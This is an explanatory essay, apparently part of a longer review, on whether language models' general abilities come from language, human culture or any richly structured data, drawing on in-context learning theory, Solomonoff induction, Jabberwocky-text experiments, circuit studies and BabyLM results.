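Gopnik's group treats a model's success as a sign that imitation is enough and its failure as a sign that something more is needed. This is a workable way to sort abilities, but no test score by itself could count against the view, so researchers have to decide in advance what the training text could have taught. Yiu and colleagues tried to do this with an imaginary machine and invented words, but some models' answers cited the group's own earlier papers about the machine.

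If the multiplication experiment succeeded with related methods also removed, that would be evidence against the strong version, but the weak version could still be true. If a network developed broad reasoning from raw video that contained no speech or writing, that would undermine Levine's argument, because the network would have had no human thinking to copy. It would also undermine Rothschild's view, so the result would not decide between language and culture.

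Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. If models were no less accurate in rare situations than in equally difficult common ones, the account of models as summaries would look wrong. A drop in accuracy would be weaker evidence for the account, since almost any system that learns from examples does better on familiar cases.

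Another test would keep the text and change the learning method. Shalizi isn't convinced that neural networks are essential, and he would like someone to try "Large Lempel-Ziv", a model built on techniques best known for compressing files. If it did nearly as well as a neural network with the same text and computing power, that would suggest the abilities come mostly from the text. If it did badly, the network's way of learning would matter more than the comparison with libraries suggests. Shalizi accepts that such alternatives may do worse and thinks their failures would be instructive.

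In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell argues that models are poor at discovery because they don't update in response to direct contact with physical reality. Reinforcement learning on code does give a model some feedback from outside human text, though a computer is a very small part of the physical world. If a model trained this way found a useful method that wasn't in its training text, the cultural explanation would be incomplete for that model, but it could still be right about what the model learned in pretraining.

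## The view that any richly structured sequence would do

A third view is that a network could get general abilities from any richly structured sequences, whereas the arguments from language and from culture both treat human text as special. On this view, a network that has to predict many different sequences, each with its own hidden rules, must learn to work out the rules from the part it has already seen. That skill would be useful for almost any problem, and a network could learn it from music, DNA or the output of random programs as well as from books.

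Predicting ordinary text already requires some of this. "Three eggs, 200 g of sugar" probably comes from a recipe, so "flour" is more likely to follow than "verdict". Because the training data contain so many kinds of document, a model has to recognise which patterns apply to the current text to predict it well.

### Prediction as an average over rules

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the standard account of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. They gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". The model gave "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody had trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that pretraining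 already required the same kind of inference. Short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts them better if it recognises the pattern.

In their account, the model's prediction is an average over possible rules, weighted by how well each rule fits the context:

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | h, c) p(h | c), where p(h | c) ∝ p(h) p(c | h)

Here c is the context so far, x is a possible next token and the sum runs over the possible rules h. The prior, p(h), is how common a rule is before the model has seen any context, and p(c | h) is how probable the rule makes the context. The symbol ∝ means we multiply these two numbers for each rule and scale the results to add up to 1.

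Suppose that every training sequence follows one of two rules. The first picks numbers at random from the 50 even numbers between 2 and 100, and the other from the six powers of two between 2 and 64. Both allow repeats. Nine sequences in ten use the even numbers. The model now sees 8, 2, 32. All three terms fit both rules, but the even-number rule could easily have produced something else, so it gives this sequence a probability of only (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. The powers of two give it (1/6)³, or 1 in 216. Multiplying by the priors gives:

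even numbers: 0.9 × 1/125,000 = 0.0000072

powers of two: 0.1 × 1/216 = 0.000463

After scaling, the powers of two have 98.5 per cent of the weight and the even numbers 1.5 per cent. The probability that 16 comes next is therefore 0.985 × 1/6 + 0.015 × 1/50, or about 16 per cent, while the probability of 10 is 0.03 per cent. After the first term alone, the powers of two had 48 per cent of the weight, so the model's prediction would have been less certain.

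*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model uses only the most probable rule instead of averaging over all of them. In the example, such a model would have picked even numbers after the first term and switched to another rule after the second.

Nobody has to program this calculation into a network. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain that a fully trained network would make these predictions because no others would give it a lower average error. If 16 follows 8, 2, 32 in 16 per cent of cases, a network that gives it any other probability has a higher average error. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and they can do so without keeping a list of rules.

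The formula works equally well whether h is a grammar, a tune or a computer program, which makes the third view attractive in theory. But Xie and colleagues assume that the rule behind the prompt is among those that generated the training data. If a rule has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. The account therefore explains how a model could apply a familiar kind of rule to a new case, but it can explain general abilities only if a very wide range of rules generated the training data. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that each document comes from a simple statistical process, which is not how people write.

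### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The widest range that anyone knows how to define is every rule that a computer program can express. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers all of them and gives more weight to shorter programs. If U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, the weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum includes every program p that makes U produce an output beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The number M(x) is the probability that U would produce such an output if someone chose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. To find the probability that a particular symbol comes next, we divide the weight of the sequence with that symbol added by M(x).

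The preference for short programs matters when several rules fit a sequence perfectly. After 1, 2, 4, doubling predicts 8, while adding 1, then 2, then 3 predicts 7. If the shortest program were 20 bits long for doubling and 23 bits long for the other rule, doubling would have 2³, or eight, times as much weight. A predictor that considered only these two programs would give 8 a probability of about 89 per cent.

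Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that if a program of N bits generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff's ideal predictor makes at most N mistakes, however long the sequence is. It always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^−N, so the total can't halve more than N times.

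No computer can run this predictor exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. But Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of short random programs and proved that this kind of training would approach Solomonoff's ideal, given unlimited data and a network able to learn from it. They add that in-context learning in large language models could be a rough approximation of that ideal, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) develops a similar idea. If that is right, human text may be useful mainly because it is so varied.

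### Structure from random computation

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses a comparison from an information theory textbook to explain how a model can learn something useful from random data. A monkey at a typewriter has to hit every key correctly to produce the works of Shakespeare, while a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints them, which is still extremely unlikely but much less so. For example, the 15-character Python program print("ab"*500) produces 1,000 characters of regular text. Passing random input through a computer therefore produces far more structure than random typing does.

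Bloem used neural networks with random weights as his computers. He fed random characters into one network, then fed some of the output into another, and trained a transformer to predict the results. Because the networks kept changing, the transformer could improve its predictions only by learning patterns that many of them shared, such as that a character common at the start of a sequence tends to be common at the end.

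Such a general skill is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all predictors perform equally well when averaged over every possible task. That average consists almost entirely of noise, since fewer than one in 1,000 strings of bits has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Bloem assumes only that real data come from some computation combined with some randomness, and some predictors are better than others on such data. This assumption probably holds for anything a language model could learn.

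The link from theory to practice is much weaker. Bloem proves that repeated passes through random networks can imitate any computation, but the proof relies on a random network happening to carry out one step of a universal computer. This has to happen again at every step, so the guarantee soon becomes too weak to matter. His trained model predicted Wikipedia and program code better than a simple statistical model that looks only at the last few characters, but it failed some easy artificial tasks, such as predicting six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem accepts that a truly universal model would have no trouble with these tasks and calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement.

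Other researchers have reported in-context learning in models trained without any language, including Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*.

### Universal computation before training

A result from January 2026 seems to make text even less important. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that a language model can in principle carry out any computation if it keeps adding its output to its input.

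Lewandowski and colleagues used a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end and deletes the first symbol. If the rule for AB is to add C, the string ABBA becomes BBAC. A Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules can imitate a universal computer. They found a prompt that made one of Meta's Llama 4 models follow all 1,857 rules correctly, so running the model repeatedly on a growing string can reproduce any computation. Chatbots don't normally work this way, because the method reads from the front of the string and needs unlimited memory.

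They then repeated the test with small, untrained networks with random weights. These networks can't follow written instructions, so the researchers trained one helper network to translate the symbols into inputs and another to translate the outputs back. Once the random networks were large enough, every attempt succeeded. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) reports a related result for random transformers in which training changes only the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

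Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training on text gives a model what they call programmability, meaning that people can get the computation they want by asking in ordinary language. They also conclude that the model's capacity to compute does not come from this training.

This distinction matters, but it doesn't show that text contributes little. A new laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't suggest a diagnosis until someone installs software that does. The random networks needed similar help, because the helper networks had to be trained to fit rules that the researchers already knew. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on random, meaningless programs. It could then run programs for binary addition and multiplication, but a person still had to write them.

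General abilities include finding a suitable method as well as carrying it out. When someone asks a model whether a contract is fair, the model has to work out which clauses matter and what would count as unfair. A prompt could in principle spell out a procedure for this, but writing it might require most of the legal knowledge the user wanted. Programmability therefore covers much of what supporters of the language and culture explanations are trying to explain. The universality result mainly shows that raw computing capacity does not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

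### Which rules matter to people

The main objection to the third view is that a general rule-finder would still lack the concepts and priorities that human tasks depend on. A doctor's notes contain countless regularities, including the doctor's favourite abbreviations, but patients care about the ones that predict illness, and the mathematics of prediction does not favour those. Grau-Moya and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which trains models on data generated by random programs. Books, code and conversations fit the tasks people want done because people wrote them, but data from random programs may not.

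Random programs rarely produce even elementary mathematics. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) sampled 164 million of them and looked for five kinds of number sequence. They found arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. When they instead trained one model to write programs that a second model could learn from, examples of all five kinds appeared within 512 rounds of training. A search can therefore favour some programs over others without human text, but it favours those a network can learn from next, which may have nothing to do with medicine or law.

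Cowsik and colleagues propose a formula that separates the two things a model needs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

L is the prediction error and N is the size of the model. D_u is the amount of universal structure in the training data, such as copying and nesting, which appears in many kinds of sequence. D_c is the amount of contingent information, which depends on the particular world the data come from. The other letters are constants. Ordinary text increases both D_u and D_c. Generated programs increase only D_u, so the term with D_c stays the same however long training lasts. The researchers offer the formula as a hypothesis to explain their results, and all their models had fewer than 25 million weights. But it is hard to dispute that computation alone cannot reveal the date of a battle or the side effects of a drug.

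Solomonoff's guarantee leads to a similar conclusion. If the shortest program that generates medical writing is a billion bits long, even the ideal predictor might make up to a billion mistakes before it learns to predict that writing. Most of those bits come from what doctors have observed and recorded.

Supporters of the third view can reply that a small amount of text, added later, could provide the missing concepts and priorities. The Bayesian account gives this reply some support, because each new example multiplies the odds. In the number example, each power of two multiplies the odds of the powers-of-two rule over the even-numbers rule by 50/6, or about 8.3, so seven of them would outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it. A model already good at finding rules might therefore need only a few examples to learn which ones people care about. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich make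 a related argument about children, who become fluent after tens of millions of words, while models train on tens of trillions. They attribute the gap to the expectations about language that children bring with them, and suggest using artificial data to give models similar expectations.

The arithmetic suggests that a model might learn a single rule from a few examples, but people use an enormous number of rules and facts. Seven examples that teach a model what a quadratic equation is won't also teach it contract law, and many facts can't be inferred from any others. The reply is therefore more plausible for skills such as logic and elementary mathematics, which use a few rules repeatedly, than for fields that require a lot of specific knowledge. That would fit the weak version of the cultural explanation, in which text supplies only the facts.

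Bloem's results fit this more modest position. After training on artificial data, his model improved faster on Wikipedia or Linux source code than a model that started from random weights, but both ended up at a similar level. Cowsik and colleagues likewise describe their method as a possible complement to natural data, not a replacement. Neither experiment tested whether a small amount of text is enough for broad reasoning. To show that, a model trained on artificial sequences and a little text would have to reason about subjects such as medicine and law nearly as well as a model trained on far more text.

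## The view that form and content cannot be separated

The views considered so far disagree about whether a language or what people have written in it contributes more, but they all treat the two as separate. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten give a reason to doubt that they are. They argue that the compact code is itself a product of collective intelligence. If so, anyone who learns the vocabulary has already learned some of the culture.

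A child who learns the word "debt" also learns that one person can owe another something long after the goods have changed hands, and that the second person can demand repayment or forgive the debt. Somebody once had to work this out, but every later speaker learns it with the word. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten think a vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions. Because speakers of a language learn roughly the same ones, they can combine them in ways that others will understand, such as "national debt" or "a debt of gratitude".

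This position combines Rothschild's idea of language as a compact code with Gopnik's view of it as a cultural technology, so the success of models trained on text is as consistent with it as with either view alone. It is hard to deny that every language carries some culture, but it is much less clear whether this makes it impossible to work out what language and culture each contribute to the models' abilities.

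### Counting without number words

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten's main example is exact number. They cite a study of adults in Nicaragua as evidence that people without a word for seven don't pick up the idea of exactly seven just by living among clocks, prices and bus timetables.

The Pirahã and the Mundurukú are two Amazonian peoples. The Pirahã language has no words for exact numbers, and the Mundurukú language has none above five. Earlier research found that adults in both groups often fail to match larger sets exactly. But their daily lives also give them little reason to, so the cause could be culture rather than language. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) separated the two possibilities by testing four deaf adults who had never learned Spanish or a sign language and who communicated with hearing friends and relatives through their own gestures,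 called homesigns. These adults had jobs and handled money, and three of the four did better than chance on every money task, such as judging whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note.

The researchers showed the homesigners cards with different numbers of items and asked how many there were. The homesigners held up the right number of fingers every time for one, two and three items. Above three, with no time limit, they were exactly right on 44 per cent of trials. Previous research suggests that people don't need language for very small sets, although *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children who meet their first language late have difficulty even with these. In other tasks, the homesigners had to produce as many objects as they had seen or felt. For sets larger than three, they succeeded on 33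 per cent of trials, against 91 per cent for hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and 94 per cent for deaf users of American Sign Language. Lack of schooling and deafness therefore don't explain the difference.

The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. In one task, an experimenter put objects in a box and held up that many fingers. If the experimenter then stirred the objects or did something else that left their number unchanged, the homesigners repeated the gesture on 97 per cent of trials. If the number changed, they never repeated it. Their wrong answers on the matching tasks also centred on the right answer. But they lacked a reliable way of finding the exact number.

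This result may not favour language over culture, even though the homesigners had the numerate culture and lacked the language, because the part of language they lacked may be a cultural invention. Gizmodo's *Without language numbers make no sense* reported Spaepen as saying that her experiments did not show which part of language matters, but that she suspected the count list, the memorised sequence "one, two, three". Columbia University's *Numbers and Numerosity* describes research on deaf Nicaraguans that partly supports her suspicion. Signs for numbers emerged in Nicaraguan Sign Language over several decades, so people of different ages had different chances to learn them. Adults with no memorised list could not accurately count items shown one after another. People who learned a list late in life could, though they made more mistakes than those who had learned one as children. However,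 some adults without a list could still find the exact size of a large set in certain situations.

A count list is a very good example of culture inside a vocabulary, because it is both a fixed sequence of words and a procedure that people invented for measuring sets. *The counting principle makes number words unique* goes further and argues that words for all but the smallest numbers have exact meanings only where people have an established counting routine.

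Pirahã has its own grammar and vocabulary but no count list. A language can therefore exist without this piece of culture, even though everyone who learns ordinary English encounters it. Number words show only that a particular language comes with particular inherited concepts, not that form and content are inseparable in general.

### One pronoun that needs both

A better case for the general claim comes from single predictions in which grammar and knowledge of the world depend on each other. Suppose a model has to translate "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large" into French. The English "it" could refer to either object, but in French the model has to choose between "il" for the trophy (*le trophée*, masculine) and "elle" for the suitcase (*la valise*, feminine). Making this grammatical choice correctly depends on knowing that an object may not fit in a container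 because the object is too large or the container is too small. The right word is therefore "il", but it would be "elle" if the sentence ended in "too small".

A model needs both kinds of knowledge to predict the pronoun better than chance here. Imagine many sentences like this one, half of which need "il" and half "elle", and a model that only has to choose between the two. If it assigns the right pronoun a probability of p, its error is −log₂ p bits. A model that has learned the nouns' genders but not how objects fit can't determine which object "it" refers to, so it assigns each pronoun a probability of 1/2, for an error of 1 bit. The error is also 1 bit if the model has learned how objects fit but not which pronoun goes with which noun. With both kinds of knowledge, the error falls close to zero.

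Neither knowledge of grammar nor knowledge of the world reduces the model's error by itself, so the whole improvement appears to come from whichever the model learns second. A model that learns grammar first improves when it learns about the world, and the reverse happens if the order is switched. We cannot determine from the finished model which kind of knowledge was responsible for the improvement.

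Many predictions depend almost entirely on knowledge of either form or content, as in the earlier examples about the cabinet keys and the tallest mountain. The pronoun example shows that the two can be inseparable in one prediction, but it doesn't show how common this is in ordinary text.

### Where the grammar stops

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty mentioned earlier in connection with video, seems to offer a way of dividing up a whole text. Let T be the text and S its grammatical skeleton, which is what remains if we delete words such as "trophy" and "fall" but keep the word order, the endings and small words such as "the" and "of". Then

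H(T) = H(S) + H(T | S)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the skeleton, and the second is the uncertainty that remains about the words once we know the skeleton. The equation is exact because the text determines its skeleton, so the uncertainty about both together, H(S) + H(T | S), equals the uncertainty about the text alone.

If we call the first term form and the second content, their sizes depend on what we put in the skeleton. Imagine a tiny language with sixteen equally likely sentences, such as "The girls fall". Each contains one of four nouns (girl, boy, trophy or suitcase) in the singular or plural, and one of two verbs (fall or move). The two terms add up to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the skeleton records only whether the noun is singular or plural, there are two equally likely skeletons, so form accounts for 1 bit and content for 3. English grammar also separates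 people from things, since we write "the girl who" but "the suitcase which". If the skeleton records that too, form accounts for 2 of the same 4 bits and content for the other 2.

Linguists disagree about which account of grammatical structure is right. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, favour construction grammar, which treats a language as a large collection of patterns ranging from very specific to very general. "Kick the bucket" is at the specific end, and the template subject, verb, object, object ("Lisa bought Mary a book") is at the general end. In between are patterns such as "jog ___ memory", which accepts "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". One could describe that restriction as a rule of English or as a fact about envelopes, and construction grammar doesn't require a choice between the two.

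This is a serious problem for any claim that a particular share of a model's abilities, such as 30 per cent, comes from language. It is less of a problem for experiments, because once researchers have chosen a skeleton, both terms have definite values, and researchers can measure how those values change under different conditions.

### What a skeleton gives away

Some experiments do almost exactly this, giving a model the skeleton of a text and asking it to restore the rest. Researchers call such a skeleton Jabberwocky text, after Lewis Carroll's 1871 poem, which puts invented words into ordinary English sentences. The technique predates chatbots. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a collection of such sentences made to separate grammar from meaning in tests of what models represent internally.

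In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words in 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction with nonsense words. They kept word endings, numerals, punctuation and most small words, so "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate each passage into normal English and used software to score how similar the translation was to the original, with identical texts scoring 1. The average score was 0.59, compared with 0.43 when they scored the translation against a random passage of the same genre.

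They also replaced every content word with the same word, "BLANK", so the text no longer showed when a word recurred. The average score stayed at 0.59. It fell to 0.50 when they removed auxiliary verbs and prepositions, and to 0.48 when they removed the numerals and capital letters. The score therefore depended a lot on small words and other surface clues.

Memory of the original passages doesn't seem to explain the result. In nine pairs of passages on matching topics, unpublished student essays scored 0.61 and texts from the model's training data scored 0.69. The difference was not statistically significant, and one unpublished essay scored 0.92. But nine pairs are too few to rule out a real difference, and GPT-5.1 restored a text almost perfectly only when it had probably seen it before.

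The structure of an English text reveals more about its content than most people would guess, at least to a reader that already knows a lot about the world. In one passage, models filled the gap in "my BLANK and I" with "partner" or "spouse", and never with "dog", which fits the grammar equally well. In a passage whose structure suggested a pet, "dog" did appear. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas disguised a post from someone who had bought Dutch breakfast bacon and wanted to know if it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef. The word helped because the model could combine the structure of the post with what it knew about Dutch food. Lupyan and Yang conclude that a system capable of this can't keep grammar, word meanings and general knowledge separate.

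However, the models also got details wrong. They could tell from the skeleton of one passage that it was about American federal law overriding state law, but in all their experiments Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas never saw a model recover that the labels it discussed were for hearing aids. The examples they print have cigarette labels instead. In a disguised news story about American football, the model identified the sport and the contract but named the wrong teams. Skeletons seem to reveal what kind of thing a text is about, and the model fills in whatever is typical. The form gives little clue to an unusual fact, so in principle researchers could change the fact without changing the form.

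Other features of the experiments make them weaker evidence for inseparability. The words that remained, such as "his", "against" and "into", have meanings, so the skeletons were never pure form. The similarity score is also crude, because a translation that gets the gist right and most details wrong can score about the same as one that does the opposite. And although the ability appears to depend on a lot of pretraining, base models, which have only been pretrained, could not do the task at all. Only models with further training in reasoning did it well. The results therefore show what a reasoning model can do with a skeleton, not how closely form and content are connected in a model that has only learned to predict text.

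*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks that resemble learning an invented language. The correct answers would be very unlikely strings in ordinary text, but a model can work them out from instructions in plain English. Models could produce answers that matched the answer key or came close. This suggests they can transfer a meaning to an unfamiliar form, which would be hard to explain if they stored form and meaning as one.

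### Do models use separate circuits?

Perhaps training produces a boundary inside the network between grammar and other abilities, so we don't have to choose where grammar stops. Mahowald and colleagues raised this possibility when they argued that models might do better at functional tasks if they handled them separately from formal ones, as the human brain appears to. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for such a boundary in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025).

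They searched for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a task almost as well as the whole network. To find one for verb agreement, they compared how a model processed "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They then ran the model on the first phrase but replaced the signals outside the candidate circuit with signals from the second. If the model still preferred "are", the circuit contained most of what mattered. They measured this with

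F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the whole model's score, m_C is the score with only the circuit intact and m_∅ is the score when every signal comes from the wrong phrase. For agreement, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If m were 0.8, m_∅ were −0.7 and m_C were 0.575, F would be 1.275/1.5, or 0.85. That was the threshold the researchers used, and for each task they took the smallest circuit that reached it. The circuits were tiny. On average, verb agreement needed 0.71 per cent of a model's connections.

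Five of the tasks were formal, including verb agreement, plurals of made-up nouns and choosing "she" after "heroine". The other five were functional, such as naming a capital city, remembering which box contains an apple and giving a war an end date later than its start date. If models had a single system for linguistic form, the formal circuits should have shared many connections with each other and few with the functional ones. But the median overlap (shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit) was only 0.15 for two formal tasks, compared with 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each.

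A different measure gave some support to the distinction. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and scored it with F, where 1 would mean that the circuit did as well as the whole model. The median F was 0.11 among formal tasks and 0.14 among functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between formal and functional tasks, depending on the direction. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks ended up together. The grouping was clearer when they looked at individual neurons or whole components instead of connections.

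The difference between the groups is small compared with the differences within them. A circuit for one formal task is nearly useless for another, which we would not expect from a general grammar system. The study covered only ten tasks and used one threshold. Its categories also illustrate the problem it was meant to address. Completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" counts as formal and completing "France, whose capital" with "Paris" counts as functional, though many people would call both facts.

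*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) presents stronger evidence that some processing of form is independent of content. It compares grammars based on how phrases nest inside each other, as in human languages, with artificial grammars based on the linear order of words. Models were better at judging the human-like grammars, and the advantage remained, though smaller, when nonsense words replaced the real ones. Mostly the same neurons mattered for ordinary English and for the nonsense-word sentences, and these neurons depended only slightly on meaning.

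Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten can accept all of this. They expect models to develop specialised circuits for things like verb agreement, and they agree that diagnosing a patient probably uses different ones. But they deny that this makes diagnosis independent of language. Their reply is fair, because a circuit shows how a model does something, not what it learned it from. A model could have a separate circuit for diagnosis and still have learned to diagnose entirely from the words doctors use to describe illness. Shared circuits wouldn't prove a shared origin either, so studying circuits is unlikely to settle what language and culture each contribute.

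### Testing a distinction with no sharp border

Experiments need changes that affect form much more than content, or the reverse, but they don't need a sharp border between the two. The French pronoun allows this on a small scale. If we replace the suitcase with a bag (*le sac*, masculine), the answer is "il" whichever object is too large, so a model no longer needs to know how objects fit. If a model that knows its French genders does well on bags and badly on suitcases, the problem is its knowledge of objects, wherever we think grammar stops.

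The same approach works for training data. A developer could swap the names of Paris and Rome throughout a body of text. This would change some facts but not the structure of the sentences, under any analysis a linguist is likely to propose. Or the developer could move every verb to the end of its sentence, which would change the grammar but leave nearly all the facts recoverable. Neither comparison depends on whether "who" marks a grammatical category or a fact about people. The dispute over where form ends and content begins only affects changes near that boundary, such as removing the number words from English.

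In the pronoun example, a model that knows both the grammar and the facts about objects saves 1 bit. Removing either kind of knowledge loses that bit, so the two losses add up to 2 bits although the total benefit is only 1. Two experiments that each remove one kind of knowledge can therefore both show a large effect, but the effects can't meaningfully be added together or treated as shares of a total. To measure how much the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other, researchers would have to compare models that have both, either one alone, and neither.

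## What models trained on a child's amount of text can and cannot do

Models trained on only about as much text as a child hears are the closest researchers have to models with a language but little cultural content. They learn much of English grammar but do little better than guessing on simple questions about the world. This is good evidence that grammar alone does not produce general abilities. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that language produces them, because a small body of text lacks other things besides cultural content, and those gaps could also explain the poor results.

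### The BabyLM challenge

Most of the evidence comes from the annual BabyLM competition, which began in 2023. Its main track limits training text to 100 million words, and a smaller track limits it to 10 million. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) compares the larger amount with what a child has encountered by age 13. K2-Horizon's pretraining text was more than 100,000 times as long as the 100-million-word limit.

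*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the standard 100-million-word collection. About 29 million words are speech addressed to children, 26 million come from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from recorded conversations. The collection therefore has some cultural content, since it includes encyclopaedia articles, and even a story about a trip to the shops contains some information about money. But it has very little law, medicine or mathematics compared with the web. Entrants may also build their own collection within the same limit.

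Since 2025 the rules have also limited a model's total training text, counting repetitions, to 1 billion words in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one. The organisers introduced the limit partly because models improved when trained on the same text many times, which favoured teams with more computing power. With the limit in place, they saw no strong relationship between computing power and average score in the two text-only tracks.

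The 2025 competition attracted 32 models. The winners mostly changed the network or the training task. One team, for example, trained its model to restore hidden words and hid the words that were hardest for the model. The 2025 winner scored 58.4 on the organisers' average of language tasks in the main track, while GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design, scored up to 63.0. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 competition, which adds a multilingual track.

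### How the tests compare probabilities

BabyLM scores grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other, which differs very slightly, is not. A pair of this kind would be "The sisters of the singer are tired" and "The sisters of the singer is tired". BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs, each for a different construction. The model doesn't have to answer a question. The software uses the model's next-token probabilities to calculate the probability of each sentence,

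p(sentence) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

and marks the model right if the grammatical sentence has the higher one.

In the example, the first five words are the same, so they contribute the same factor, q, to both products. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 6 per cent and "is" 4 per cent, and gives "tired" 1 per cent after either. The two sentences then have probabilities of 0.0006q and 0.0004q, and the model scores the point. It would score the same point if it gave "are" 90 per cent and "is" almost nothing. BLiMP therefore measures how often a model gives the correct sentence the higher probability, but not how much higher. A model that guessed would score 50 per cent.

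EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, covers simple facts about objects, space and people. Here the context changes while the sentence after it stays the same. For example, the contexts might be "The bucket is full of water" and "The bucket is empty", each followed by "The bucket is heavy". If C₁ is the full bucket, C₂ the empty one and T the sentence that follows, the model is right when

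p(T | C₁) > p(T | C₂)

Because T is the same on both sides, the model gains nothing from T being a common sentence. Grammar doesn't help either, since both combinations are grammatical. The model must have learned that water adds weight, or at least that people who mention full buckets tend to call them heavy. Random guessing also scores 50 per cent here.

### The size of the gap

The clearest comparison is in Meyer's *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), which gives scores for the organisers' GPT-2 models at both budgets. The 100-million-word model scored 74.7 per cent on grammar (BLiMP) and 54.4 per cent on world knowledge (EWoK). Meyer's model, which learns how to split words into pieces as it trains, did better on grammar but only slightly better on knowledge. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, found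 a similar gap between grammar and knowledge with a different kind of network, on both the standard BabyLM text and a collection they chose for its educational quality.

| Model | Words of training text | BLiMP (%) | EWoK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard text (Meyer) | 10 million | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-2, standard text (Meyer) | 100 million | 74.7 | 54.4 |
| Meyer's best model, standard text (Meyer) | 100 million | 78.2 | 55.4 |
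| BLaLM, standard text (Haller and colleagues) | 100 million | 75.7 | 51.8 |
| BLaLM, educational text (Haller and colleagues) | 100 million | 74.5 | 55.7 |

The raw percentages understate the gap, because random guessing would score 50 per cent. If a model could answer a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. On that assumption, the GPT-2 trained on 100 million words could answer 49 per cent of the grammar questions and 9 per cent of the factual ones without guessing. The version trained on 10 million words could answer 30 per cent and 1 per cent. These estimates are rough, because models have consistent biases and don't choose at random when they can't answer a question.

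Some BabyLM models do much better on grammar without a matching gain in knowledge. Charpentier and colleagues report that a few of the 2025 models were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on the grammar test BLiMP, while the models they compared scored only in the low fifties on the knowledge test EWoK. Leading models also score close to chance on GlobalPIQA, a newer test of everyday physical knowledge. Guessing gives 37.5 per cent on this test, which mixes questions with two and four options. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that ten leading models on the 10-million-word leaderboard of 8 September 2026 scored between 36.1 and 40.7 per cent. The same models scored between 67 and 73 per cent on BLiMP.

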